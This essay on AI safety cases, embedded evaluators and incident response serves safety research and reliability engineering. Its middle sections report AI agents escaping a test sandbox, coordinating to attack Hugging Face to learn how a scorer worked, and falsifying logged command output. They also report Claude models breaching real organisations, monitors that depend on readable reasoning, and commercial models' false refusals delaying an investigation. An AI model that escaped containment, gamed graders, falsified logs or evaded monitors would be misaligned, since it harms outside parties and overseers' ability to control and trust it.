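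Some standards apply to the organisation instead of the product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and EU law, cites ISO 42001. That standard requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. A company can do all of this without showing how often its model fails.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

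In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

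People who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. AI developers have an added incentive to do this because a failed safety case delays a product.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. They fear that AI developers will produce such documents by testing a finished model and calling it safe because the tests found no problems. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, Feakins and colleagues would also include evidence about earlier choices, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons. OpenAI's guidelines partly follow this approach, since they apply during training.

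Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply applies to safety cases done properly, so Greenblatt's objection still holds for a company that writes its safety case after deciding to release a model.

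Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the search for defeaters part of building the safety case. Reviewers record each doubt, and the developer must answer it with evidence, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar exercise called a pre-mortem, in which people suppose that a training run has gone wrong and explain how it could have happened.

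Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which such a search succeeded. A developer had tried to keep a program from depending on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. The developer had believed the claim, so a review of the documents alone would probably have missed the fault.

Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The Nimrod Review had proposed that name as a replacement for "safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A written case against release could still help reduce confirmation bias if its author has enough time and access to make it a good one.

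Independent review, the other standard reply, can also fail. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved work it had not properly checked. Even a good review leaves some doubt. If an argument has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and reviewers would find such a flaw nine times in ten, a clean review lowers the chance to about 1%. The table above shows that this much doubt limits a claim of one in a million to 1 in 100 unless other evidence reduces the risk.

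David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the main problem was the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care and that new rules alone won't fix this. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

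### Embedded evaluators and audits

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still require limited redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

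OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets out the work and its main limits.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
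| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
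| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment closely resembles a review of a safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim may be especially hard to support if later models' reasoning is as hard to monitor as Astra's. Apollo will also report which questions it could not assess.

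In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the November agreements fall well short of this. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Talking to staff can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

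thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could therefore approve the argument in a safety case while the company failed to operate the safeguards it describes.

Evaluators may also lack the time to examine what they are allowed to see. After an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, found that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

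The companies choose these evaluators and can decline to renew the agreements. OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but that accord is voluntary. Illinois, by contrast, is making audits a legal requirement. But if the law doesn't define acceptable evidence or a tolerable risk, an auditor can check only whether the company kept its own promises.

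Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. OpenAI has said that standards could provide common definitions of high-quality evidence and minimum levels of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements,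 such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Because perplexity measures ability, a regulator could use it to decide when to ask for a safety case, but not how low the risk must be. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

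## Detecting, containing and learning from failures in operation

However good a system's safety case is, the harm from its failures also depends on how quickly somebody notices and stops them. If failures happen f times a year, each lasts t hours, and each does harm at a rate of h per hour, the expected harm per year is

f × t × h

Suppose an agent starts leaking customer records once a year, at 1,000 records an hour. An operator who takes eight days to notice and stop the leak loses 192,000 records, while one who takes 30 minutes loses 500. To get the same reduction by making the agent more reliable, the developer would have to make leaks 384 times rarer.

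A fast response can't help if the harm is done before anyone can act. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the live database in nine seconds.

Safeguards also break, sometimes silently, as when a monitor stops receiving logs. Suppose a safeguard breaks once every L days on average, the operator tests it every T days, and a repair takes R days. A fault then goes unnoticed for about T/2 days, and the safeguard is out of action for a share of the time equal to about

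(T/2 + R) / L

If a safeguard fails every 1,000 days on average, takes two days to repair and is tested every 100 days, it is out of action 5.2% of the time. Daily tests reduce this to 0.25%, of which repairs account for 0.2%. An operator who needs the safeguard to work 99.9% of the time must therefore repair it faster or stop the system during repairs.

### Near misses in aviation

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but didn't. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly cleared a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew that had not received the warning made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

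The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. In most cases, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

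These reports help people find causes before anyone dies. They can't provide a failure rate, because people choose what to report and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

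OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It relied instead on sandboxes without direct internet access, network controls and security monitoring. The agents could still fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal server that OpenAI had installed partly so that the agents would not need to contact outside sites.

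That server was a common cause of failure for several safeguards. Agents that should have been isolated used it to leave one another messages, and previously unknown flaws in it gave them a way onto the internet. Until early July, many of the agents also shared a login.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Tens of thousands of agents had started the tests. Most of the agents that found the board had tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI says in the technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

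Many agents already had answers they had obtained by cheating, and wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this effort did not raise their scores, because the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

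The agents' decisions were far from independent. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Lohn's calculations leave out such sharing, so they would understate the danger from a group like this.

### Warnings and response times

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. The entries below come from the technical report.

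| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not make the significance clear to those who led the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator access to Artifactory, after an outage | Rebuilt the server, closed the known flaw and resumed tests on 7 July |
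| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Began stopping tests after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

The repair on 5 July closed one route to the internet, but the agents still had reasons to look for others, and they were back online just after midnight on 8 July. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

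Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by then and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

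The delay after the alert on 19 July also mattered. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents first stole stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and took full control of an underlying machine about an hour and a quarter later. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert from its reasoning monitors unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule on 19 July would probably have prevented both events, but not the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended on 13 July.

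Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the attack with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run itself. False refusals can therefore lengthen the response to someone else's failure. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

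### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), the news prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by an outside partner.

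Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found all three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest breach had therefore gone undetected for about three months, although Anthropic found it within a day or two of starting to look.

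The causes differed from those at OpenAI:

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Unknown flaws in a package server | A configuration error |
| Models' view of their targets | Some recognised that the targets were real and outside the task | Mistook real systems for simulated ones |
| First clue for the developer | A security alert | Another developer's announcement |
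| Time from breach to discovery | About 8 days | Up to about 3 months |

Correct network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents without any change to the models, but OpenAI's agents searched for a way out, so closing one route was not enough. Still, both model behaviour and infrastructure contributed in each case. A Claude model that checked whether its target was real could also have avoided a breach, and OpenAI's agents needed flaws in the server to get out.

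Outside suppliers played a part at both companies. OpenAI ran another company's package software, and Anthropic used another organisation's test environment. If several developers use the same test contractor, one wrong setting can affect them all, so clean results from two of them are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible because a developer can check a contractor's network settings before each test.

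### What the record leaves out

Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of test runs examined, which allows an incident rate to be estimated. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company examined more than 141,000 runs. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000 if the runs were independent.

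We can infer little about ordinary use from that rate. A model could break into a real system only in runs where the internet was open by mistake. If there were 1,000 such runs, the rate among them would be 3 in 1,000. The testers also told the models to attack computers, and few customers ask models to do that.

For most other incidents, nobody has published the number of runs or uses, and many incidents may never come to light. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed the breach. With three cases, the share of such breaches that victims notice could be from about 1% to 91%. Public databases have the same gap. A rise in entries in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents could mean more failures, more use of AI or more reporting.

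Developers also decide much of what outsiders learn. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. Wijk and colleagues could choose their own methods and request more data, but OpenAI set the dates in scope. The agreed scope left out the questions a reliability engineer would most want answered: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it responded and how training had produced the behaviour.

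Even a complete log may contain false entries. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands. Every case they found was a small experiment, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. The technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read.

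### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary written by AI, says that Anthropic also halted training temporarily, tightened security and reorganised some of its work.

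A pause gives engineers time to repair safeguards, but lowers the later failure rate only if they use it well. OpenAI reports several lasting changes:

- Monitors must read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that involves tools. For Astra-class models, this applies whenever they use tools.
- Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff can stop the activity. OpenAI wants the most serious alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown eventually.
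- Engineers are adding separate layers of network isolation, so that one compromised service does not open a way out.
- OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they did not. The monitors also depend on readable reasoning.

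In another experiment after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests. OpenAI can't always use such measures when it tests the most a model can do, because they may hide some of the model's ability. A monitor that only watches doesn't hide that ability, so not having one in July is harder to justify.

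Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity), and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He favoured abandoning technologies, such as nuclear power, where he thought such an accident could be catastrophic.

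Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this prediction, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. People there treat small errors as warnings, rehearse emergencies and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flight operations if they see a danger. Critics reply that the researchers chose organisations with good records, and that luck may partly explain those records.

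The breach of Hugging Face supports Perrow in part. A server that OpenAI installed to limit outside access became the main way out. Impossible tasks, long running times and training in teamwork combined with that server to produce a result OpenAI's staff had not foreseen. The last stage was also tightly coupled, since agents went from one compromised process to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

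But the earlier stages moved slowly. More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access in May and the breach in July, and people saw warning signs in between. An organisation like those the Berkeley group described might have stopped the tests on 27 June. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can show that the alert is false resembles the sailor's duty to halt flights. If false alarms are common, the rule will often interrupt work needlessly, and staff under pressure to finish a training run may be tempted to dismiss alerts.

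Anthropic's incidents fit Perrow's theory less well. He distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from those caused by the failure of one part, and a wrong network setting is a failure of one part. A routine check at the start of each test could have caught it.

Both theories also come from studying systems whose parts do not search for weaknesses. When a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators stopped the leak by closing off the line, but an AI system might look for a way around such a fix. High-reliability organisations have usually had years to learn how their equipment fails, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

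### Learning before a catastrophe

Anthropic's review shows that one company can learn from another's accident within days. To make such learning routine, METR proposes that developers log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. A confidential reporting system like aviation's might bring in more reports, but aviation waives penalties for pilots' honest mistakes, and such a waiver is harder to justify for a company that chose to run a risky test.

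Learning from near misses prevents a catastrophe only if people remove a fault before it does its worst. Suppose that each time a fault shows itself there is a chance c that the result is catastrophic. If the result is harmless, there is a chance r that people notice and remove the fault. The probability that the catastrophe comes first is

c / (c + (1 − c)r)

If c is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

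| Chance that a near miss leads to a repair | Chance that a catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |

If there are 100 separate faults of this kind and one near miss in ten leads to a repair, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs in May, June and early July but didn't remove the underlying problem, so the share of near misses that lead to a repair (r) can be well below 100% even at a company with experienced security staff.

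The value of c matters more, because if half of all occurrences are catastrophic, even perfect learning leaves a 50% chance that the first one is a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were easy to learn from because they discussed their plans openly and began with small violations. A model that hid its intentions until it expected to succeed might give no harmless warnings.

High-reliability organisations, such as navies operating aircraft carriers, face a version of this problem because they can't learn by letting disasters happen. They rely on drills and simulated emergencies instead. AI developers can do the same by planting faults, attacking their own safeguards and timing how long staff take to respond. Such drills can show whether an alert reaches someone who will stop the system. They are less useful for predicting what the model will do, because it may detect the drill and behave differently.
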